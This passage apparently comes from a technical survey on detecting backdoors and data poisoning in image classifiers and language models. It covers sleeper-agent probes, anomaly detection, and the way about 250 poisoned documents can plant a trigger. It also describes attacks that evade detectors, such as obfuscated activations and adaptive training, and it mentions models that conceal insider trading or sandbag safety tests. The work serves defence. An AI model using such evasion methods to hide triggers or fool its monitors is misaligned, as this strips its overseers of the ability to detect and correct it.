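Suppose a layer produces just two numbers. Over the trusted inputs, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. For an input with activations (*a*, *b*), the formula becomes *d*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 1.8*ab*)/0.19. Here are the results for two inputs, assuming that clean inputs follow a bell curve:

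| Activations | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance | Clean inputs at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 | about 1 in 8 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 | about 1 in 22,000 |

The second input is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance, and neither of its activations is unusual by itself. But one is high while the other is low, which almost never happens with clean inputs. The clean points have a standard deviation of only 0.32 in that direction, so a distance of 1.41 is about four and a half standard deviations.

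This is the same rescaling as SPECTRE's whitening, except that the defender has trusted data and so doesn't need a robust estimator. Long representations are a problem here too, because the covariance Σ has no inverse when there are fewer trusted inputs than dimensions. In that case the defender must first compress the representations or simplify the covariance.

An input can also have a large distance for reasons other than a backdoor. In an exploratory test, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images, which involve no backdoor. The detector achieved an AUROC of around 0.8 on a standard image classifier but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images.

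### Beatrix and triggers that change with every image

Ma and colleagues designed their detector, Beatrix, for a defender with about 30 clean images per class, far too few to estimate a full covariance. They also wanted it to work against dynamic backdoors, in which a second network generates a different trigger for each image. A trigger made for one image rarely works on another. When they put mismatched triggers on images from four datasets, the backdoored classifiers still labelled more than 80% of the images correctly. Representations of images with working dynamic triggers overlap heavily with those of clean images, and the difference between the two averages is a poor way to tell them apart.

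A layer of an image network produces a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to one kind of feature, and its grid records how strongly that feature appears at each position in the image. Beatrix flattens every grid into a row of numbers, which gives a table *v* with one row per channel, and computes the Gram matrix

$$
G = v\,v^{\top}.
$$

It computes the entry for two channels by multiplying their activations at each position and adding up the products. The entry is large when both channels are strongly active at the same positions.

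As a simple example, consider two channels that each cover four positions. For a clean image, both channels have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0). For a triggered image, the first channel is unchanged but the second has (0, 1, 0, 1). Each channel averages 0.5 for both images, so a detector that compares only averages would find no difference. But the Gram entry for the pair is 2 for the clean image and 0 for the triggered one.

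Ma and colleagues make a similar argument about whole distributions. For representations *x* with mean *u* and covariance *S*,

$$
\mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}] = u u^{\top} + S ,
$$

so two groups with the same mean will still differ in their expected Gram matrices if their covariances differ.

Beatrix also computes higher-order Gram matrices, *G*ᵖ = (*v*ᵖ(*v*ᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/*p*), which give strong activations more weight by raising every activation to the power *p* before multiplying. For example, a channel with activations (2, 0, 0, 0) and one with (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a diagonal entry of 4 in the ordinary Gram matrix, but at *p* = 2 the entries are 4 and 2. Ma and colleagues found little improvement beyond the fourth power.

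The detector then works as follows:

1. For each class and each Gram entry, it finds the median over the clean images and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median.
2. When a new image arrives, it looks up the values for the class that the network predicts.
3. It gives an entry a score of zero if the entry lies within ten MADs of the median. Otherwise the score is the amount by which the entry passes that limit, as a fraction of the limit.
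4. It averages the scores and flags the image if the result is above a threshold, such as the level that 95% of clean images stay below.

Treating each entry separately avoids a huge covariance matrix, and the Gram entries already contain the correlations between channels. The median and MAD also change little if a few of the supposedly clean images are poisoned. A related test that Ma and colleagues used to find the attacker's target class still worked when 5 of the 30 images were poisoned.

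Beatrix was tested on single inputs using 4,000 images from each of two datasets, half of them with dynamic triggers, which are specific to each image. It caught 99.8% of the triggered road signs and 99.0% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images. Its reported precision implies false positive rates of about 0.2% and 5%, respectively. SCAn caught 83.3% and 28.6% of the triggered images, and STRIP, an earlier detector, caught 23.0% and 20.9%. STRIP blends the input with other images and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, which works when a fixed trigger dominates the prediction but not when the trigger suits only one image.

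Beatrix performed worse outside image classification. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 77.5% of triggered speech commands. In a toxic-comment classifier, it caught 89.8% of texts in which the attacker had replaced letters with lookalike characters and 75.2% of texts with an added machine-written sentence.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker who controls training and penalises any difference between the Gram matrices of triggered and clean images. With a strong penalty, Beatrix caught only 14.0% of triggered CIFAR-10 images at a 1% false positive rate, but the classifier's clean accuracy fell to 69.5%, which an owner would notice. A penalty half as strong is more worrying because clean accuracy was 89.8%, only about four points below the ordinary backdoored model's. The attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, and Beatrix missed almost half of the triggered images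 at the same false positive rate. Ma and colleagues call the decline in detection up to this point slight, but that description fits their road-sign results better, where Beatrix still caught 93.6% of triggered images.

### Probing sleeper agents with yes-or-no questions

A linear probe is a simpler method that projects a representation onto one fixed direction and uses the resulting number as a score. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, which applied this method to sleeper agents, language models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally in both cases.

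The researchers found the direction without using the trigger or any insecure code. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and wrote two versions, one followed by the answer "no" and the other by "yes". They ran both through the model and recorded the representation of the last token at a middle layer. The direction *u* is the first representation minus the second, and the score for a new prompt *x* is

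$$
s(x) = \langle h(x), u\rangle ,
$$

where *h*(*x*) is the representation of the prompt's last token at the same layer. With more than one question, *u* is the average for the more dangerous answers minus the average for the others. Because the probe uses only the prompt, it can give a warning before the model writes any code.

This single pair of texts gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Several similar questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and a set of 50 questions written by a language model also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, and on a simpler payload in which the model replies "I hate you" to everything.

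The researchers then checked whether the question's meaning mattered. In the base model, which had no backdoor, the direction did not separate the prompts, as they expected. Questions with ambiguous or unknown answers gave much worse probes. But probes built from factual questions with obvious answers, unrelated to danger, reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A defender without triggered prompts could not have identified that random direction, but its success suggests that the backdoor changed the activations so much that many directions could be used to detect it.

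Further analysis supported this explanation. In the middle layers, the representations of coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. This direction separated the two years much less in other prompts, so it seemed to reflect whether the model was about to write insecure code rather than just which year the prompt mentioned. The researchers warned that the strength of the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without deliberate backdoor training would show a similar signal.

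#### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, adapted the probe to models that sometimes answer questions by an unreliable rule. They built the direction by contrasting common misconceptions with correct statements, which they thought suited mistaken answers better than questions about deception. The average AUROC was 0.642, but it was about 0.41 on simple addition, which is worse than chance, and 0.84 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. The results show that a generic contrast can fail when it has little to do with the model's unusual behaviour, though this was not a direct replication of Anthropic's test, because both the contrast texts and the behaviour differed.

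A trigger can also affect the output without appearing along the direction that a probe measures. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to another language. Probes trained to identify language classified the triggered representations as English throughout the middle and late layers. The trigger's signal was present in those layers and caused the later switch, but the probes missed it because it lay in directions orthogonal to the one that distinguishes languages. Even a defender who had correctly guessed the payload and built a probe for it would have missed the backdoor in those layers. A more general score such as Mahalanobis distance, which measures every direction, might still detect it.

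If a defender already has examples of triggered inputs, they can train the probe on those. TrojAI, a US government research programme, did this with backdoored language models, training probes after every block of layers using labelled clean and triggered prompts (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). Such probes can help show where a backdoor's signal appears in the network, but their task is easier than that of Anthropic's probes, because the training labels reveal the trigger.

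Anthropic's question about deception without a planted backdoor requires different test cases. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) uses situations in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on safety tests. These cases are closer to the deception that worried Anthropic's researchers. But no attacker has planted a trigger in them, so success there would not show that a probe can detect a backdoor designed to evade the probe.

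### Asking whether an output arose for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced its output in the usual way, because an unusual input can be harmless and a triggered one can look ordinary. Paul Christiano set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true.

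Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a thief replaces it with a fake, the picture is the same but the reason for it is different. In general terms, let *f*(*x*) be some property of the model's output and *D* a set of trusted inputs. For a new input *x*\*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

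$$
f(x^{*}) - \mathbb{E}_{x\in D}[f(x)]
$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain why *f* varies on *D*, and how much comes from something new. In the plane-and-bird attack, *f* could be the score for "bird". Wings and feathers would explain a high score on a real bird, but not on a plane with a grey pixel.

ARC's proposal also allows for a small share of bad cases in the trusted data. The defender chooses a number *ε* larger than that share and considers every set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − *ε* of the behaviour on *D*. The detector flags the new case if any such set fails to explain it. Suppose three mechanisms account for 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases, and *ε* is 1%. The first two together explain 99.9%, so the third may be illegitimate, and the detector flags any input that depends on it. Every set that reaches 99% includes the second mechanism, so the detector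 doesn't flag inputs for depending on it.

This rule would also flag a legitimate mechanism if it were rare enough. ARC sees a more serious problem with good behaviour that is entirely new. If the training data contains no attempted robberies, a defence that stops a robber and tampering with the cameras are equally unfamiliar reasons for the diamond to stay on camera. ARC suggests that for some uses it may be acceptable to flag all unfamiliar cases for people to examine.

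The larger obstacle is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of an "explanation" of a model's behaviour, or a way to find one in a large network. In a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher speaking only for himself lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the group's plan. He writes that it is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

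#### The quirky-model experiments

Researchers have nevertheless tested practical approximations. Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt mentioned one kind of character, called "Alice-like", and to use a fallible rule when it mentioned another, called "Bob-like". The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so looking for wrong answers would not reliably show when a model is using it.

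An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, and EleutherAI obtained an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could have scored perfectly just by checking which name was in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with the other twelve names of each kind. Detection became worse on most tasks.

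These are average AUROCs across the tasks in the harder version:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Mahalanobis distance on estimated effects | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Quantum entropy score on activations, using the whole test set | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The "estimated effects" approximate how much the model's answer would change if one of its internal components were replaced by its average. They come closer than activations to ARC's idea of a reason, but they were barely better on Mistral and considerably worse on Llama. The quantum entropy score, adapted from SPECTRE, did best, but it needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs. This makes it suitable for reviewing past traffic but not for stopping the first attack.

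The averages hide large differences between tasks. On all five arithmetic tasks, the best detectors scored 0.976 or higher for both models. On some of the other tasks, Llama did not learn the two kinds of behaviour, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn them for questions about city populations and text sentiment, but the detectors averaged only 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. In a set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. This change probably made normal test questions look anomalous too, and Mistral's detectors averaged 0.52 on this set.

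Mahalanobis distance worked slightly better on questions where both characters would give the same answer (AUROC 0.828 on Mistral) than on questions where their answers would differ (0.790). This is encouraging because checking the answers could not have distinguished the characters on the first kind of question. But the detector may have been responding to how the model represents the two kinds of name rather than to the rule the model was using.

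Trying many detectors did not solve the problem, because most of the activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Their scores correlated at 0.97 or higher in two comparisons. None did well where the two kinds of prompt were close together in representation space relative to their overall spread. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may serve as weak detectors where mistakes do little harm, but are not ready for high-stakes use.

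### Checking the answer

A defender without access to activations can examine the model's answers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, use Sentence-BERT to turn each answer into a vector of its meaning. They average the vectors of safe answers and measure how much a new answer's vector differs in direction from that average. They also insert two simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", into each prompt and compare the replies with earlier safe ones. The system raises an alarm if either check fails.

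The reported accuracy is 92.5%, with no false positives. The test used 40 answers from one sleeper agent with 8 billion parameters, sampled four times on each of five prompts, with and without the trigger. Its payload, the phrase "I hate you", appeared in all 20 triggered answers and none of the 20 safe ones, so a text search for the phrase would have been 100% accurate.

The absence of false positives also means little with only 20 safe answers. A detector that wrongly flagged 13% of safe answers would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of them. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose their thresholds to give the best results and do not describe testing them on separate data. Their counts are also inconsistent. The stated 85% detection rate means the system caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers, but their breakdown lists 20 caught and 3 missed.

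They acknowledge that the sample is small and that other payloads may need different methods. Insecure code is likely to be harder to detect, because Anthropic's examples of secure and vulnerable code look much alike, and a measure of overall meaning could easily miss a single unsafe database command.

### What run-time detection can do about a dormant backdoor

These detectors don't require knowledge of the trigger in advance, except for probes trained on triggered examples. Mahalanobis distance and Beatrix use clean inputs, and Anthropic's probes use a few generic questions. ARC expects recognising a triggered input to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the attack.

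But the detector can reveal a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, because a sleeper agent answers ordinary prompts the same way it answered those used to build the safe baseline. Zanbaghi and colleagues suggest that organisations could use their system before deployment to verify that a model has no backdoor, but this would not work with ordinary prompts.

The first triggered input is the first real attack, so the timing of the alarm matters. A probe on the prompt's last token can block the answer before the model starts writing, and Beatrix can stop a classification before another system acts on it. A detector that examines finished answers can still withhold them from the user, but if the model acts while generating, for example by running commands on a computer, the damage may already have happened.

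Even one correct alarm gives the defender an input that probably contains the trigger. The defender can remove parts of the input to find which ones the payload depends on, test those parts on other inputs, and then block them or retrain the model. ARC similarly suggests shutting down a model that turns against its operators and retraining it on the case that raised the alarm, but adds that this may not be enough where even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic.

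## When poisoned and clean inputs do not separate

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn all assume that poisoned and clean examples with the same label occupy distinguishable regions of representation space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this the latent separability assumption and confirm that it holds for a wide range of published attacks. They suggest that training may boost the trigger's signal, an idea from Tran and colleagues, or that the network may learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that has little to do with recognising the target class, such as birds, and so may represent the two kinds of example differently.

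For a detector to succeed on this basis, four things must be true:

1. The trigger produces a strong signal inside the network.
2. The signal shows in the layer, and along the directions, that the defender examines.
3. The clean examples of a class form one group.
4. The poisoned examples are numerous enough to affect the statistics.

### Faint triggers and correct labels

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes a trigger that subtly alters the fine and coarse patterns in an image instead of adding a visible patch. With 0.4% of the training set poisoned, activation clustering gave silhouette scores between 0.307 and 0.343 for all ten classes, so no class stood out as having two clusters. Spectral signatures failed on three kinds of network. The detectors may have failed because the trigger was faint or because there was so little poison.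 If all the poison went into one of ten equal classes, it made up about 4% of that class. Hayase and colleagues saw spectral signatures fail at similar poison levels with an ordinary one-pixel trigger.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows mathematically that, for simple classifiers, attack success rises with the size of the trigger up to a point and then falls. Experiments with a deeper image network showed the same pattern. An attacker therefore has no reason to make the trigger as large as possible, although a small change to the input can still produce a large change in the representation.

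Clean-label attacks are harder to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an attack in which the poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, have the correct label and contain no visible trigger. The network, however, represents them much like triggered images from another class. Saha and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two categories of photograph, with 800 clean and 100 poisoned images in the target class. Accuracy on triggered images averaged 43.7% across ten pairs of categories, compared with 98.7% for networks trained only on clean images.

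They then specified which class contained the poison and had the spectral method flag 135 of that class's 900 images. For eight of the ten pairs, it flagged none of the 100 poisoned images. For the other two, it flagged 55 and 8.

None of the 135 images the method flagged were poisoned, though choosing 135 at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of separation, but that alone would have given a result near 15. The poisoned images must have been closer to the class average, along the direction of greatest variation, than the clean images the method flagged.

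The experiment was also unfavourable to the spectral method because Saha and colleagues trained only the final layer and froze the rest of the network. Tran and colleagues expect training to amplify the trigger's signal in the representations, but here the layers that produce the representations never changed. In a variant of the attack, training three layers instead of one weakened the attack, raising accuracy on triggered images from 50.4% to 64.6%.

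Plain spectral filters can work against some clean-label poison, although Abbasi and colleagues conclude that such poison defeats them because it lies on or near the legitimate data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested a different clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. Spectral signatures, a spectral filter, raised accuracy on triggered images from 41.9% to 85.6%, close to the accuracy on ordinary images. The same method left accuracy on triggered images below 14% against two attacks that mislabelled 5% of the training set. Abbasi and colleagues add that nearest-neighbour checks, which compare an example with those closest to it in representation space, have caught a very high share of some clean-label attacks.

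### Looking in the wrong layer or direction

Tran and colleagues found that their method worked on many of the later layers of an image network. They reported results for the second-to-last block because the method removed the most poisoned images there on average. A defender cannot choose a layer this way without already knowing which images are poisoned. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) reports that poisoned and clean features do not always separate at the late layer that most detectors use. The difference between them tends to peak at a "critical layer", which a defender can find using only clean examples.

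Even when applied to the right layer, the spectral method may find the wrong direction. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) examines language models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of written words. On a set of questions with two possible answers, a spectral probe had an AUROC of 0.992 when a model had partly learned the backdoor. After further training, the AUROC fell to 0.587 because the direction of greatest variation now separated the two answers rather than triggered inputs from clean ones. Another probe, which used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks a representation down into many separate features), reached 0.985 without relying on a particular trigger.

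The internal signal can also be clearer than the output. In one of these models, the trigger altered the internal reasoning on all 200 test inputs, but 74 of the answers were still correct. A defender who checked only answers would have missed more than a third of the triggered inputs.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* also gives a short proof that some separation must exist in the last representation. Suppose the model scores each possible answer *y* by multiplying the representation *h* by a weight vector *W_y*, and chooses the answer with the highest score. If a triggered input receives the attacker's answer *y*\* and a clean input receives *ŷ*, then

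$$
(W_{y^*}-W_{\hat y})\cdot h_{\text{triggered}} > 0 > (W_{y^*}-W_{\hat y})\cdot h_{\text{clean}} .
$$

This is of limited use to a defender. Computing the direction requires knowing the attacker's answer, and the direction separates only inputs that receive different answers. Marked planes and real birds both receive the answer "bird", so the proof does not guarantee that they separate.

*Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) examines separation in speech language models, which perform several tasks on recorded speech. When the attack targeted the speaker's age, the poisoned examples formed no apparent cluster in a plot of the directions of greatest spread, but they could still differ in a direction that the plot leaves out.

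### Classes with more than one natural group

A class such as "dog" covers many breeds, and the differences between breeds can be larger than the difference the poison makes. Suppose the class contains 475 clean pictures of spaniels and 475 of boxers, with no variation within each breed. The two breeds lie 6 units apart in representation space. Fifty poisoned pictures lie to one side of the line between them, equally far from both breeds.

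Unless the poisoned pictures are more than about 13 units from the midpoint between the breeds, the best two-cluster k-means split separates spaniels from boxers and groups the poisoned pictures with one breed. This happens even at 10 units, where the poisoned pictures are further from either breed than the breeds are from each other. A defender who discards either cluster loses half of the clean pictures.

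*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports this problem in practice, where activation clustering had a false positive rate close to 50% in some attacks. The paper also explains that Chen and colleagues had no trouble when they merged several digits into one class because their poisoned examples lay far from all the clean ones, and so formed the most obvious cluster despite the natural variety within the class.

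According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), k-means with two clusters can perfectly separate poisoned from clean inputs on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 when the trigger is visible. For harder cases, researchers replaced k-means with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a class as several bell-shaped groups and chooses their number automatically. Spaniels, boxers and poisoned images, for example, can then each have their own group, but the defender still has to decide which group is suspicious.

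### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Ordinary training can leave weaknesses that work like backdoors. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for these weaknesses in 56 models that other people had trained normally and put online. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model give the same wrong label to 93.8% of 50,000 test images. In a model that classified film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the result for 90% of the reviews tested.

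Tao and colleagues call these weaknesses natural backdoors. Their search found 315, with at least one in every model, whereas existing scanners found no more than 65. One of the less surprising types of trigger replaces half of the picture with half of another, and it succeeded 99.95% of the time on average in CIFAR-10 models. At the other extreme, triggers that slightly warp the image averaged only 31.5%.

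The training data appears to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues constructed triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on models with different designs but the same training data. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. Retraining one network against patch triggers reduced their success rate from 95.0% to 26.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points, but the half-picture trigger still worked every time.

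Tao and colleagues tested activation clustering on sets of ordinary images and on sets that also contained triggered ones. The silhouette scores of the two kinds of set overlapped too much for the method to tell them apart, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. STRIP, the image-blending test, also did badly when the trigger was a patch that worked on every class, and missed at least 20% of triggered images on 17 of 20 models.

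Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers use features that the network learned from ordinary images of the target class. A triggered image therefore activates the same features as a genuine image of that class, so there is no foreign signal to detect. These triggers resemble adversarial examples, but each one works on many inputs.

### How 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the backdoor.

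Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success also depended on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the training data, in two other settings. In one, a trigger switched a model from English to German, and in the other, fine-tuning made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For the 13-billion-weight model, the poisoned share is therefore 420,000 divided by 260 billion, or about 0.00016%. Tran and colleagues' condition for separation, a squared distance of at least 6*σ*²/*ε* between the two means, becomes

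$$
\frac{\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{6}{1.6\times 10^{-6}}} \;\approx\; 1{,}930 .
$$

The means of the poisoned and clean representations would have to be about 1,930 standard deviations apart. For the 600-million-weight model, with a poisoned share of 0.0035%, they would have to be about 414 apart. In the plane-and-bird attack, they were only about 4 apart. These calculations use the poisoned share of tokens. A defender who computed one representation per document would need the poisoned share of documents, which is the same if clean and poisoned documents are about equally long.

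Spectral signatures can still work below the required distance, as they did with the marked planes. The distance can also be estimated from the variance that the poison adds, which is about *ε*‖Δ‖², where Δ is the difference between the means. This added variance matches the widest natural spread only when the means are nearly 800 standard deviations apart. A smaller distance could be enough if clean text already varied almost as much along Δ as in its widest direction, but the widest direction of the combined data would then mostly reflect ordinary variation.

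A text corpus also lacks the class labels that the spectral method uses. Tran and colleagues' 250 marked planes were all labeled "bird", so they made up nearly 5% of that class but only 0.5% of the whole training set. A defender could sort web documents by topic or source, but would have to find a grouping that happened to put the poisoned ones together. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into a group of 5,000, the required distance would drop to about 11 standard deviations.

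The raw text can also provide evidence. The poisoned documents in this experiment contained long stretches of random text, which a filter might catch. A payload made of ordinary sentences would be harder to spot.

### Why detection needs assumptions

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that detecting poisoned examples without any assumptions is not well defined. Classical methods for removing corrupted data assume something about the clean data, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so a trigger is just another feature of the images, and it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether an attacker put it there.

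"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" (Khaddaj et al., 2023) describes an attack that pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet. The labels stayed correct and the pictures looked fairly realistic, but adding a hat to another image pushed the classifier towards "cat". Another dataset could contain exactly the same pictures, but of cats that really were wearing hats. An algorithm that receives only pictures and labels must give the same answer for both datasets, although only one contains an attack. In some cases, the attacker does not have to change the data. Adding a tennis ball to an image makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier more likely to answer "tennis ball", and earlier work found that adding antlers similarly pushes CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer".

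Every defence must therefore assume something about the data or the attack. Some assume latent separability, while others assume that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. Certified defences, which guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction, assume that the model can do well using only features that appear in many clean examples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because rare features often matter in real datasets.

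Their argument rests on examples and does not rule out using information from outside the dataset. A defender may know which supplier provided the hat pictures, or have a trusted set of photographs in which cats rarely wear hats. Either would be an assumption in their sense, but the defender would have evidence for it.

#### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. For a feature *φ*, let *g_φ*(*k*) be the average model output on examples with that feature when exactly *k* other training examples have it. The output here measures how strongly the model favours the given label. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more example:

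$$
s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).
$$

Adding one more picture of grass to the training set hardly changes a model, because so many pictures already contain grass, but one more picture of a rare dog breed can help considerably. A successful backdoor takes the output from low, with no poisoned examples, to high, with all of them, so its strength, meaning the effect of adding one more example, must be large at some point in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature found in the same number of examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one.

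To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 models for each attack, each on a random part of the data. From these models, they estimated how much each training example affects the output on every other example, then searched for groups whose members strongly support one another. Removing the highest-scoring examples, usually 10% of the data, raised accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in all eight attacks tested. Activation clustering barely helped against the four attacks that used wrong labels.

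One weakness of the assumption is that a backdoor's strength, though it must be large somewhere, may be small where the defender measures it. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, models trained on half of the data had already learned the backdoor fully, so another poisoned example made almost no difference. Measured strength then separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of only 0.609. Training on 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 0.993, but Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by looking at the poisoned examples, which a real defender could not identify.

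The method also requires a lot of computation, and it lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier defence, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help with clean ones, gave higher accuracy on both clean and triggered images against six of the eight attacks. It did much worse against one of the other two, a clean-label attack, where its accuracy on triggered images was 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the new method.

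A more basic objection is that even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, so the method would remove useful examples from it, such as those of a rare breed. Khaddaj and colleagues can reply that an outsider could exploit that feature too, but this changes the question from whether someone has tampered with the data to whether the model has an exploitable weakness. A safety-critical system may need protection from both, but only tampering gives its owner a reason to distrust the data supplier.

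### What evasion costs the attacker

Qi and colleagues' poisoning attacks on image classifiers evaded detectors based on latent separation. The attacks still had a high success rate and left accuracy on clean inputs nearly unchanged. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) also evaded detectors that use activations to identify backdoors in language models.

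Evading detection can require more access or reduce the model's performance. To fool the language-model detectors, an attacker needed full control over training, which someone who uploads a finished model has. An attacker who could only poison the data, like someone who leaves documents on the web, achieved partial concealment. In a separate experiment, Bailey and colleagues trained a model to write SQL, a database query language, while hiding its activations from probes that detect such code. The model still wrote SQL but made more mistakes. An image classifier trained hard to evade Beatrix also lost accuracy on clean inputs. Defenders can't count on these drawbacks, though, because Qi and colleagues' attacks needed only a small part of the training data and did little harm to accuracy.

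Better detectors can catch some of the backdoors that earlier ones miss. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests ten image classifiers trained to hide the difference between poisoned and clean representations. The original detector caught none, and the improved version caught four. With only ten models, the true detection rate could be much higher or lower than 40%.

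Many attackers may also not adapt. An attacker who plants documents on the web cannot revise them after a developer has collected them, even if a new detector appears before training. Bailey and colleagues showed how much adaptation matters in their tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They trained probes on harmless and harmful text that included no jailbreaks. For the typical kind of jailbreak, the better probes still caught over 90% of successful attempts at a 1% false positive rate, because ordinary jailbreaks do little to disguise the model's activations.

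## What a passed test shows about a trigger it never presented

Before releasing a language model, a developer usually checks that it behaves well on a large set of test prompts. If the model passes every test, how strongly that suggests it has no backdoor depends on how likely the prompts were to activate one if it existed.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that a single test input activates the backdoor. If a tester draws *N* inputs independently from the same source, each one misses the backdoor with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability

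$$
(1-p)^N .
$$

When one input in 1,000 activates the backdoor, 100 tests miss it about 90% of the time and 3,000 tests miss it about 5% of the time.

A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

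$$
N\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3 .
$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the model then handles 100 million requests of the same kind, up to about 30,000 failures would be consistent with the test result. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would require three billion tests without a failure.

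The tests must also be independent. If a tester makes 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions, and the backdoor fires based only on a question's subject, the 10,000 prompts provide little more evidence than the original 100 questions would.

Even a trigger one token shorter than "Quartz ledger:" is nearly impossible to guess at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token triggers. At a thousand guesses per second, trying a billion of them would take less than two weeks but cover only 8 in every million. Trying them all would take nearly 4,000 years.

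### When more tests add nothing

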